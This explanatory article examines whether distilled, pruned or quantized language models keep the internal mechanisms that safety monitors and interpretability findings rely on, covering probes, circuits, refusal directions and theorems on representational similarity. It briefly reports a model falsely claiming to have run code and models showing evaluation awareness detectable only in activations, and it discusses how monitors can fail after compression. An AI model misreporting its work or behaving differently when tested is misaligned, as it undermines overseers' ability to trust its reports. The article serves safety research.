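# Does compressing a model preserve the internal mechanisms that safety arguments rely on?

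## How models are compressed and which safety claims depend on their internals

Model compression means making a smaller or cheaper version of a trained neural network that behaves much like the original. Developers routinely compress large language models (LLMs) because larger models cost more to run. A model with 70 billion weights, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but only 35 gigabytes when the weights are rounded to 4 bits each.

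Suppose an auditor has examined a large model, partly by testing its behaviour and partly by looking inside it, and the developer then compresses it and releases only the smaller version. Someone has to decide which of the auditor's findings still hold. The behavioural tests are fairly easy to repeat, but the internal findings are harder to carry over. They concern the large model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), and a smaller model can give the same answers with different activations. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared three models with their compressed versions and found that the smaller models kept the broad behaviour but merged, rearranged or dropped parts of the original computation.

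### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the classic form the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At each step a language model computes a score, the logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and distillation adds to it a temperature T:

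pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher one flattens them. Training then lowers the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution P to the student's distribution Q, averaged over the training text:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

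In an example with a three-token vocabulary, the teacher's logits after "The cat sat on the" are 4 for "mat", 2 for "sofa" and 0 for "moon". Student A's logits are 4, 0 and 0, and student B's are 4, 2 and −2. Each student is off by 2 on one token, A on "sofa" and B on "moon".

| | mat | sofa | moon | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | – |
| Student A, T = 1 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.128 |
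| Student B, T = 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | – |
| Student A, T = 2 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| Student B, T = 2 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

Both students rank "mat" highest, so both pass a test that scores only the top answer. At a temperature of 1, the error on "sofa" adds seven times as much to the loss as the equal error on "moon", because KL weights each token by the teacher's probability for it. At a temperature of 2, the ratio falls to about 2.4. A higher temperature therefore gives errors on unlikely tokens more weight in training, but the remaining unevenness still limits what a low KL loss can guarantee about a student's internals.

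Often the student's developer has the teacher's text but not its probabilities. The student can still learn from that text by ordinary fine-tuning, but each position then supplies one sampled token instead of a whole distribution. In the example, "moon" would appear once or twice in a hundred samples. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses the term "off-policy distillation" for both this method and probability matching on teacher-written text. According to *DistillLens* (2026), the weakness of off-policy distillation is that the student is never exposed to its own mistakes during training. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student generate the text and scoring each token against the teacher's probabilities. This trains the student to match the teacher on the kind of text the student produces, which may be quite different from the text an attacker would give it.

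All of these variants constrain the student's outputs but not its internals. Developers can also add a second loss that penalises the distance between the teacher's and student's activations at chosen layers. Because the student's activation vectors tend to be shorter, this comparison usually uses a small trained map. *DistillLens* adds a loss of this type and works with either off-policy or on-policy training.

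### Pruning, quantization and inherited weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.137 is rounded to 0.14. Pruning removes weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, typically the smallest in magnitude, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers.

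Developers often prune first and distil afterwards. NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B by removing half of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and then training what remained to imitate the original. Hugging Face made DistilBERT, a six-layer version of Google's twelve-layer BERT, by copying every second layer into the student before distillation began. Both students inherited their starting weights from the teacher. A student that starts with random weights gets only the training signal from its teacher. Many recent students start from the weights of a third model. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on text from its much larger R1.

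| Method | What survives of the original weights |
|---|---|
| Quantization | All of them, rounded |
| Unstructured pruning | Most of them exactly; zeros elsewhere |
| Structured pruning | Whole components, unchanged; the rest is gone |
| Layer copying or pruning, then distillation | Starting values, which training then changes |
| Distillation into a different pretrained model | None |
| Distillation from random starting weights | None |

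The order matters to an auditor because it determines how easily they can check whether two models share internals. A quantized model still has the original's fifth attention head in the first layer, so the auditor can check whether that head does what it did before. A student with random starting weights has no such counterpart. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, notes that researchers who compare networks usually treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary. Shuffling a layer's neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the outputs exactly the same, so two networks could compute the same thing in the same way and still look unrelated when compared neuron by neuron. Inherited weights make shared internals more plausible, but they are weak evidence on their own, since the distillation that follows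 can change every weight.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Most LLMs are transformers, which stack layers of attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLPs process each token's information separately. The model's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations that the input produces there.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from that vector. The most common kind computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the activation vector. An auditor fits w and b on labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes from a diagnostic technique in 2016 to today's safety monitors, which are used to detect high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The probes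 in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) score every token as the model generates it, so they can flag harm partway through an answer.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and researchers label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

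Probes and autoencoders show what information is present, but researchers have to intervene to learn whether the model uses it. Haskins and Adams used prompts such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", which continue until the model has to supply the next number. They measured success by the logit of the right number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. A difference of 2 makes the right number e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the last one. Ablation removes a component's activity, which they did by replacing it with its average over scrambled prompts. They kept a head or an MLP if removing it reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. Together, these form the circuit for the task, the small set of components that carries it out. In activation patching, the researcher instead runs the model on a scrambled prompt, inserts one component's activations from the intact prompt,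 and measures how far this restores the model's preference for the right answer.

### Four levels of sharing

"The student works like the teacher" can mean at least four things.

1. *Same outputs on ordinary inputs.* The models give nearly the same probabilities or answers on text like that used for distillation and routine testing.
2. *Same outputs on altered inputs.* The agreement survives when someone changes the input on purpose, with a jailbreak, an edited fact, a rare trigger phrase or an unfamiliar subject.
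3. *Same representations up to a linear map.* One fixed matrix A turns the teacher's activations R at some layer into the student's activations R′ at some layer, so that R′ = RA for every input.
4. *Same components doing the same causal work.* Heads, MLPs or directions in the student match ones in the teacher, and ablating or patching them has the same effect in both models.

Two models can agree on ordinary inputs but differ on unusual ones. For example, one model might continue a number sequence by adding one to the last number, while another might have memorised common runs such as 1, 2, 3, 4. They would agree on 1, 2, 3 but could differ on 1, 2, 3, 7. Even models that agree on every possible input may use different mechanisms, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list by different steps. Matching representations do not guarantee that two models work the same way either,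 because a teacher and its student may both represent information that only the teacher uses.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the gap. But models with the same outputs can still have different representations. Behavioural differences therefore count against shared internals, while finding no differences does little to establish them.

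The usual argument for allowing a linear map between two models' activations, rather than requiring identical activations, is that the next linear layer could undo any invertible linear change without altering what the network does. Klabunde and colleagues attribute this argument to Raghu and co-workers. Kornblith and co-workers objected that it allows too much when activations have more dimensions than there are test inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, a perfect matrix A exists between almost any two models, related or not. Kornblith and co-workers preferred to allow only rotations and reflections, which preserve angles and distances. Auditors should therefore fit the map on one set of inputs and test it on another, including inputs of the kind the safety claim is about.

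### Safety claims that rest on internals

Developers already use evidence from a model's internals when they assess it for release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes using a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short description in English. A Claude-based investigator applied it to transcripts that monitoring had flagged, and looked for places where the decoded state differed from what the model wrote. In one coding session, the model claimed that its second strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running code. The descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic judged that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment. All of the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so applying that judgement to the released version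 assumes that the internals carried over, though the two versions are much more closely related than a teacher and its student.

Figures for an earlier model suggest how much a comparison of outputs can miss. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's text showed awareness of being tested in 1.1% of the turns in a behavioural audit. In another 6.5%, only the activations suggested this awareness. If a student model reproduced every word of those conversations, its text would show the same awareness in the 1.1%, but would not show whether the student shared the awareness suggested by the activations in the other 6.5%.

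Such findings are also used in broader safety arguments. One of the numbered claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. The alignment assessment for Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026), has a section on white-box analyses, meaning analyses of internals. The four main kinds of claims that use internals differ in how much the student has to share with the teacher.

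**A probe serves as a monitor.** The compressed model must preserve the teacher's representations up to a linear map at the layer where the probe is applied. If the teacher's representations are R, the compressed model's are R′ = RA, and A is invertible, then translating the teacher's probe w to w′ = A⁻¹w gives exactly the same scores, since R′w′ = RAA⁻¹w = Rw. The developer has to know A, though, and A has to hold on misuse prompts as well as everyday ones. Copying the probe unchanged also requires the same coordinates. It is reasonable to hope that a quantized model keeps them, but a student whose activation vectors have fewer dimensions cannot. Small errors matter because monitors run at strict thresholds. At a million conversations a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 1,000 wrongly flagged conversations, and a slight shift in scores that raises the rate to 1% means 10,000. Compression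 is a drastic model update, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats the staleness of monitors after an update as a problem separate from their accuracy.

**A feature is absent.** An auditor might search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for a feature that tracks hidden loyalty to a third party and find none. For this claim to carry over to the student, a linear map from the teacher's activations must account for all of the student's. Suppose it predicts 97% of their variance. The remaining 3% may be noise, or it may contain the feature, since an average direction in a 4,096-dimensional space accounts for only about 0.02% of the variance. The claim is uncertain even for the teacher, because the dictionary contains only the features that the autoencoder learned.

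**A circuit explains a behaviour.** This claim holds for the compressed model only if the same components play the same causal roles. Suppose an auditor argues that a model behaves well because certain heads detect a condition and others act on it. That explanation doesn't cover a student that reaches the same answers by a different mechanism, so the auditor has to repeat the ablations and patching on the student. The need to retest is obvious after structured pruning, which may have removed some of those heads.

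**A direction controls refusal.** Researchers can often find a direction in activation space such that removing it makes a model comply with harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. This claim is causal, so the student must have a matching direction that also affects its refusals. A linear map A from the teacher's representations to the student's helps locate that direction but isn't enough to transfer the standard edit, which measures an activation's component along the direction r and subtracts that amount of r. Under A, the vector being subtracted becomes rA, while the vector used for measuring becomes A⁻¹r, as a probe does. These vectors are identical in the teacher but point the same way in the student only in special cases, such as when A is a rotation. So even when a linear map relates the two models' representations exactly, the standard edit can work on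 the teacher but remove the wrong amount from the student.

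## How closely distilled students reproduce their teacher's outputs

An auditor can learn something about a student's internals by comparing its outputs with the teacher's, since different outputs usually indicate different internals. Benchmark scores are a poor way to make this comparison, because a student can match its teacher's score while getting different questions right.

### Fidelity and accuracy

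Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, whereas accuracy is how often they match the truth. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs on which both models rank the same answer first:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ top answer of teacher on xᵢ = top answer of student on xᵢ ]

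The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The other measure, the average KL divergence from teacher to student, also reflects the answers that neither model ranks first.

Accurate models tend to agree even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of inputs: the 55% it gets right and the 5% that the best model gets wrong. The middle one must agree with the best on at least 70%, because both give the right answer on at least that many, even though it is no more a copy of the best model than the weakest is. To account for this, the researchers also compared each teacher with a student of a different teacher. In many cases, that student agreed with the teacher nearly as often as the teacher's own student did.

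Most of their experiments used small image classifiers, and they often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher so that it had enough capacity to match the teacher perfectly. With LeNet-5, a very small network, and many extra images of handwritten characters, agreement between student and teacher passed 99%. With the deeper ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, agreement reached 86% with their best data-augmentation scheme.

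Many students failed to match their teachers even on the distillation data, so the disagreement was not just a difference in how they generalised. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its identically built teacher on 79% of training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training did not find that solution. The researchers then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training still settled on a poor solution, but at 37.5% agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference. The researchers therefore attributed the poor match to optimisation rather than capacity or a lack of data. The result is encouraging for students that inherit trained weights, although a pruned or narrower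 student cannot simply return to the teacher's solution.

Recent language models also fall well short of matching their teachers perfectly. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher at 5.24 million positions in the student's answers to maths problems. Before distillation, the two preferred different next tokens at 13.9% of positions. Training resolved 35.5% of these disagreements but created new ones equal to 12.9% of the original number, leaving disagreement at about 10.8% of positions. Disagreement remained partly because the loss covered only the 16 tokens that the student ranked highest. Training resolved only 14.6% of disagreements where the teacher's preferred token was outside those 16, compared with 37.0% where it was among them.

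Even fairly infrequent disagreements between student and teacher can greatly affect the student's performance. Before distillation, the two models preferred the same token at 86% of positions, yet the student solved 28.4% of a sample of problems and the teacher 76.9%. When Li and colleagues replaced the student's token with the teacher's at about 90% of the disagreements, without changing the student's weights, the student's score rose to 74.5%.

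Training a student to agree more with its teacher doesn't reliably make it more accurate. In several model pairs, accuracy stalled or fell while agreement kept rising. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar disconnect in Qwen and Llama students on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation improved the smallest Qwen student's maths performance by 10.4%. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rank correlation between a student's performance and the word overlap of its written reasoning with the teacher's was only 0.01. Word overlap is a crude measure, but comparing meaning with sentence embeddings gave almost the same ranking. A student's good answers are therefore weak evidence that even its written reasoning resembles its teacher's.

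### Whether errors transfer more than correct answers

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared successes, since two good models can be right independently. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used this idea in a study of more than 4,000 models trained on images, audio and text. They compared each distilled student with two kinds of control model:

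- **Labels only.** This model starts from the same random seed as the teacher but learns from the true labels, with the data in a different order.
- **Uniform target.** This model trains with the distillation loss, but the target gives every class the same probability, so it contains no information from the teacher.

They measured the distance between the models' probability vectors, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL), and differences in the models' rankings of the possible answers and in their top answers. They counted a result as transfer only if distilled students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were on most of these measures. The table gives the share of test inputs on which each model's top answer differed from the teacher's. It shows distilled students trained with 90% of the loss weight on the teacher, and the best result for the uniform-target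 control.

| Student and data | Labels only | Uniform target | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet photographs | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| The same, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| VGGish, spoken commands | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Nano-GPT, Shakespeare | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| Pico-GPT with a Nano-GPT teacher, Shakespeare | 25.2% | 25.2% | 21.4% |

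In the first row, distillation made almost no difference. That teacher had fitted 99.98% of its training labels, so its probabilities on the training images were nearly identical to the labels and gave the student little else to learn. The teacher in the second row fitted only 84%, because random alterations to the images made them harder to memorise, and its student copied far more from it. Yet the most accurate model in that experiment was a uniform-target control, at 65.7% against 64.4% for the best distilled student. A gain in accuracy after distillation therefore doesn't prove that the student learned anything specific to its teacher.

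Mason-Williams and colleagues then split the extra agreement by whether the teacher was right. For Nano-GPT, a small model that predicts text one character at a time, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. They also planted an error by training a teacher on text with every "the" changed to "tha". On unaltered prompts, this teacher produced "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Students that relied most heavily on it averaged 436 uses of "tha" and 344 of "the", while controls trained only on labels averaged 106 of "tha" and 665 of "the".

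The loss itself explains how errors get through. If the teacher's probabilities have weight α in the loss and the true labels have weight 1 − α, then at a temperature of 1 the gradient for the logit of a wrong answer k is

Q(k) − α · P(k)

where P is the teacher's probability and Q the student's. Suppose α is 0.9, the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.05. The gradient is 0.05 − 0.27 = −0.22, and since training moves against the gradient, the student's score for the wrong answer rises.

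The figures of 10 and 2 are rates within two separate groups of inputs, those the teacher gets wrong and those it gets right. An independently trained model already agrees with the teacher on most of the inputs the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. The Nano-GPT teacher was right on 57% of characters, so the extra agreement came to about 4.3% of all characters from its errors and a little over 1% from its correct predictions. For a teacher that is right 95% of the time, the same rates would give 0.5% and 1.9%. An error here also doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the teacher, because Shakespeare's next letter is often unpredictable.

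Copying errors need not make a student worse overall. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, distilled six teachers into five small students that classify sprays of particles from the Large Hadron Collider. Distillation cut the students' KL divergence from their teachers by more than half on average, and in all 30 pairings the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student did when trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about whether to accept a background event, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. The two studies are compatible because distillation can copy errors at a higher rate than correct answers and still improve the student, especially when the teacher is seldom wrong.

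### Agreement for different reasons

Even perfect agreement can mislead if the test inputs don't distinguish between two ways of reaching the answer. Suppose a teacher classifies circles and squares by shape, but every circle in the distillation data is red and every square is blue. A student can then match the teacher on this data by using only colour. Let s be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The logit for "circle" minus the logit for "square" is 4.6s in the teacher and 4.6c in the student.

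| Input | s | c | Teacher's probability of "circle" | Student's probability of "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Blue circle | 1 | −1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Red square | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The student and teacher agree on every red circle and blue square, with a KL divergence of zero, so more distillation on such images would change nothing. They disagree on every blue circle and red square, where the divergence is about 4.5. If one test image in 1,000 is a blue circle or red square, overall agreement is still 99.9% and the average divergence is only about 0.0045. A tester can expose the difference by recolouring a circle, which changes the student's answer but not the teacher's.

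Wu, Lubana and colleagues tested distillation in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* using a behavioural definition of mechanism. A model uses a given set of input factors as its mechanism if its output stays the same however all the other factors change. Two models share a mechanism if the same changes leave both their outputs unchanged. This definition covers the cues a model relies on, but not the internal steps that process them.

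Each image in their main dataset contained three cues to its label: a photograph from CIFAR-10, a picture of clothing from the same-numbered class of Fashion-MNIST, and the position of a box of random pixels in the photograph. The researchers could include or remove each cue, which gave seven datasets with at least one cue. They used all seven to train teachers, distil students and test them, giving 49 pairings of teacher data and distillation data and 343 test results for each distillation method, with three runs of each. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18 networks, so a lack of capacity could not explain a mismatch.

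With plain distillation, which matched only the output probabilities, students tended to learn the easiest cue. When both the teacher's data and the distillation data contained the box, the student learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy but learned little from the photograph. Students could also learn to use cues that their teachers had never seen. For example, a teacher could label images correctly from the box alone, and a student that saw clothing alongside those labels could learn to use the clothing.

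Jacobian matching penalizes differences between the student's and teacher's Jacobians, the tables of derivatives that show how each output responds to a small change in each pixel. Its effects were subtle. Students learned less from cues found only in the distillation data, and in some tests they did better on cues found only in the teacher's data. The KL divergence from the teacher fell when the two datasets were identical and rose when they differed.

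Contrastive matching instead compares activations in the layer before the output, and trains the student so that a small auxiliary network can tell whether a teacher's and a student's activations came from the same input. It gave the lowest KL divergence of the three methods and strongly suppressed the box cue when only one of the two datasets contained it. However, it reduced accuracy by around 40% and trained more slowly. Wu and colleagues stopped every run after a fixed number of passes, so longer training might narrow that gap. They caution that the effects vary with the dataset and the type of data.

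None of the three methods transferred every cue, and the shape-and-colour example suggests why. Matching probabilities on red circles and blue squares does not distinguish the two models. A small change in s changes only the teacher's output, so matching derivatives could in principle reveal the difference. But Wu and colleagues matched the derivatives of probabilities, and at 99% confidence that derivative is only about 0.05, compared with 4.6 for the logit. Small changes to a red circle also never turn it into a red square. Contrastive matching, too, uses only the distillation inputs, and if two cues always occur together, either is equally useful for pairing the activations.

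A second experiment separated the data's influence from the teacher's. The inputs were strings of bits, and the correct label depended on whether a selected group of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The teacher had learned only this hard rule. In the distillation data, a simpler rule on a few other bits also gave the right label in some fraction of the examples. Students still learned the hard rule if the simple one sometimes failed, but they needed more training steps as failures became rarer. Jacobian matching reduced the number of steps. When the simple rule always worked, students never learned the hard one.

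High agreement on a test set is evidence of agreement only on similar inputs. Suppose a teacher refuses requests because they are harmful, while its student refuses them because they contain alarming words. The two will agree on ordinary requests if harmful ones usually contain such words. To tell them apart, an auditor has to test both models on harmful requests in mild language and harmless requests in alarming language.

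## Theory: when matching outputs forces matching representations

A student that gave exactly its teacher's probabilities on every possible input could still compute them by different steps. But for most language models, exact agreement forces the student's and teacher's representations in the last layer before the output to be linear maps of each other. This is a result about identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internals. It is of limited use to an auditor because real students never match their teachers exactly and most safety tools read earlier layers.

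### Exact agreement and the last layer

Write f(x) for a model's last-layer representation of the text x, a vector of m numbers. For each token y, the model also stores a vector of the same length, the token's unembedding g(y). The logit of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), so the softmax gives

P(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)·g(y′) )

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The function f includes all the earlier layers, however many there are. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT fit this formula. Ordinary image classifiers also fit it, with classes in place of tokens.

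The theorem requires a diversity condition, which roughly means that the model uses all m dimensions. In one common version, the representations f(x) must together span the m-dimensional space, and so must the differences g(y) − g(y₀) between each token's unembedding and that of a fixed reference token y₀. The second requirement takes at least m + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and representations of 768 to 1,600 dimensions. A ten-class image classifier with 512-dimensional representations can't meet the condition, because it would need at least 513 classes.

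Now take two models with the same vocabulary and the same m, at least one of which satisfies the condition. If they give the same probability to every token on every input, there is an invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every x. The proof is short. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

log( P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x) ) = f(x)·( g(y) − g(y₀) )

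The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. We can choose m tokens whose differences are linearly independent in the teacher. Let L have those differences as its columns, and let L′ have the student's differences for the same tokens. The m equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Since L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), with the same matrix for every input. That matrix must be invertible, with inverse A, because the teacher's representations span all m dimensions and a singular matrix could not produce them.

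In the sentence about the cat, the teacher's logits were 4 for "mat", 2 for "sofa" and 0 for "moon". Let m be 2 and let "moon" be the reference token. If the teacher's two difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its representation must be (4, 2). If a student has the same logits but its difference vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1), its representation must be (2, 2). For any other input, with log-ratios a and b, the representations are (a, b) and (a − b, b), so the same matrix converts the teacher's representation into the student's for every input.

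The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, which are part of the models' weights. A developer could therefore translate a last-layer probe without using example inputs to estimate A, and the same matrix would apply to misuse prompts as well as everyday ones.

Few compressed models fit the theorem's assumptions. Students made by dropping layers, such as DistilBERT, can keep the teacher's vocabulary and the length of its representations. A narrower student cannot match a diverse teacher exactly, because the teacher's logits vary in m independent directions and the student's vary in fewer. A student built on another developer's model often has a different vocabulary. No student trained in practice matches its teacher exactly. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen student whose most likely token still differed from its teacher's at about 10.8% of positions.

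Separately trained models show some of the predicted similarity. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and compared the representations with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two sets of vectors match after linear transformation. The last layers were much more similar across models than the three earlier layers they checked. In a separate experiment with small image models, similarity increased with training data and network size.

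### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Suppose a teacher and student classify a photograph of a truck.

| | Truck | Car | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.998 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| Student | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |

The KL divergence is 0.0019 × ln 19 − 0.0001 × ln 19, or about 0.005 nats, which would be a very good match in a distillation run. But the log-ratio of car to horse is 2.94 in the teacher and −2.94 in the student. By the equation in the proof, that log-ratio is the dot product of f(x) with a fixed vector, so the truck's representation is on the car side in the teacher and on the horse side in the student. A linear map could undo this difference for one photograph, but it may not be able to if the models differ on the neighbours of many classes at once.

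Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, turned this into a theorem. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, there are two models at least that close whose representations are far from any linear map of each other. Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions:

1. Draw each class's unembedding as an arrow of length ρ from the centre of a circle. Place each image's representation so that it points closest to the arrow of its own class.
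2. Make a second model by shuffling the arrows among the classes. Move each image along with its class's arrow, keeping the angle between them. Both models still rank the same class first for every image, but the classes have new neighbours. With a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.
3. Lengthen all the arrows in both models. Every logit grows in proportion, so the top class's probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

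The KL divergence between the models then shrinks towards zero, although no representation has moved. A simulation of the construction gave these values:

| Arrow length ρ | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same reasoning applies to ordinary training. If each input has a single correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss even if their representations are unrelated.

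Trained networks can end up in shuffled arrangements too. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The mean CCA between these two models was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs did not match closely. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, and a language model's representations have thousands. In another experiment, on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on KL alone, but it does not imply that a large student's last layer will usually differ from its teacher's.

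### Logit distance

The remedy in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, is to measure closeness in a way that gives unlikely outputs full weight. Let u(x) be the teacher's logits after subtracting their mean, and u′(x) the student's. The squared logit distance is

d² = average over x of Σ ( u(x)ᵧ − u′(x)ᵧ )²

where the sum runs over every token or class y. For the truck, the logits differ by 0, 2.94 and −2.94, so d² is about 17. In the cat example, students A and B were each off by 2 on one token. Both have a d² of 2.67, although A's KL divergence was seven times B's.

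A small logit distance guarantees similar last layers. For two models with m-dimensional representations,

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (m·μ)

where μ is the variance of the teacher's logits in the direction where they vary least, out of the m available. Suppose m is 4,096 and μ is 1. To guarantee a mean CCA of 0.9, d² must be no more than about 410. Spread over 128,000 tokens, that allows a typical error of less than 0.06 per logit. Even a mean of 0.9 would leave room for a tenth of the directions to have no counterpart in the student.

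A further bound applies to linear probes. If one reads a concept perfectly from the teacher's last layer, some linear probe on the student reads it with a KL error of at most ½c²d². The constant c depends on how the teacher probe's weights relate to the teacher's unembeddings, and is small if the concept strongly affects the token probabilities and large if the probe reads a direction that barely affects them. The guarantee is therefore weakest for concepts that barely affect the output, which are often the ones an auditor wants to probe.

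KL divergence does limit logit distance if neither model ever gives any token a probability below some τ. In that case,

d² ≤ ( 4·log(τ)² / τ ) · KL

A similar but weaker bound holds if only one of the two models meets this condition. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/128,000, because the probabilities sum to 1. The factor is then at least 4 × 11.76² × 128,000, or about 70 million. Guaranteeing a d² of at most 1 would require a KL divergence of about 0.000000014 nats or less, even in the unrealistic case where every token is equally likely. If the least likely token has a probability of one in ten billion, the factor rises to about 21 trillion. The bound may be very loose for a particular pair of models. In the truck example, it allows a d² of up to 18,000, but the actual value is 17. However, Nielsen and colleagues proved that the bound's dependence on τ cannot be improved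 by more than logarithmic terms, so a guarantee that covers every pair of models cannot be much stronger.

An auditor should therefore not infer anything about the last layer from a low distillation loss. If the auditor has access to both models, they can measure the logit distance directly, whatever loss the developer used. When the student learned only from the teacher's text, or from a loss restricted to the student's own top 16 tokens, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, training did not directly constrain most of the logits.

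### What logit matching preserved in experiments

In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether the choice of loss matters in practice. They trained one group of students to minimise KL divergence, another to minimise the absolute error in the logits, and a third to minimise the squared error. They used five teachers for each dataset and trained five students with each loss for each teacher.

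The most informative dataset contained generated images of birds, each labelled with one of 33 classes and one of 33 values of an attribute, such as crest colour. The teacher learned to predict both from a last layer of only ten dimensions. The students learned only from the teacher's class outputs. The researchers then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the attribute from each model's last layer, where guessing would score about 0.03.

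| Bird images | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit error | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit error | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

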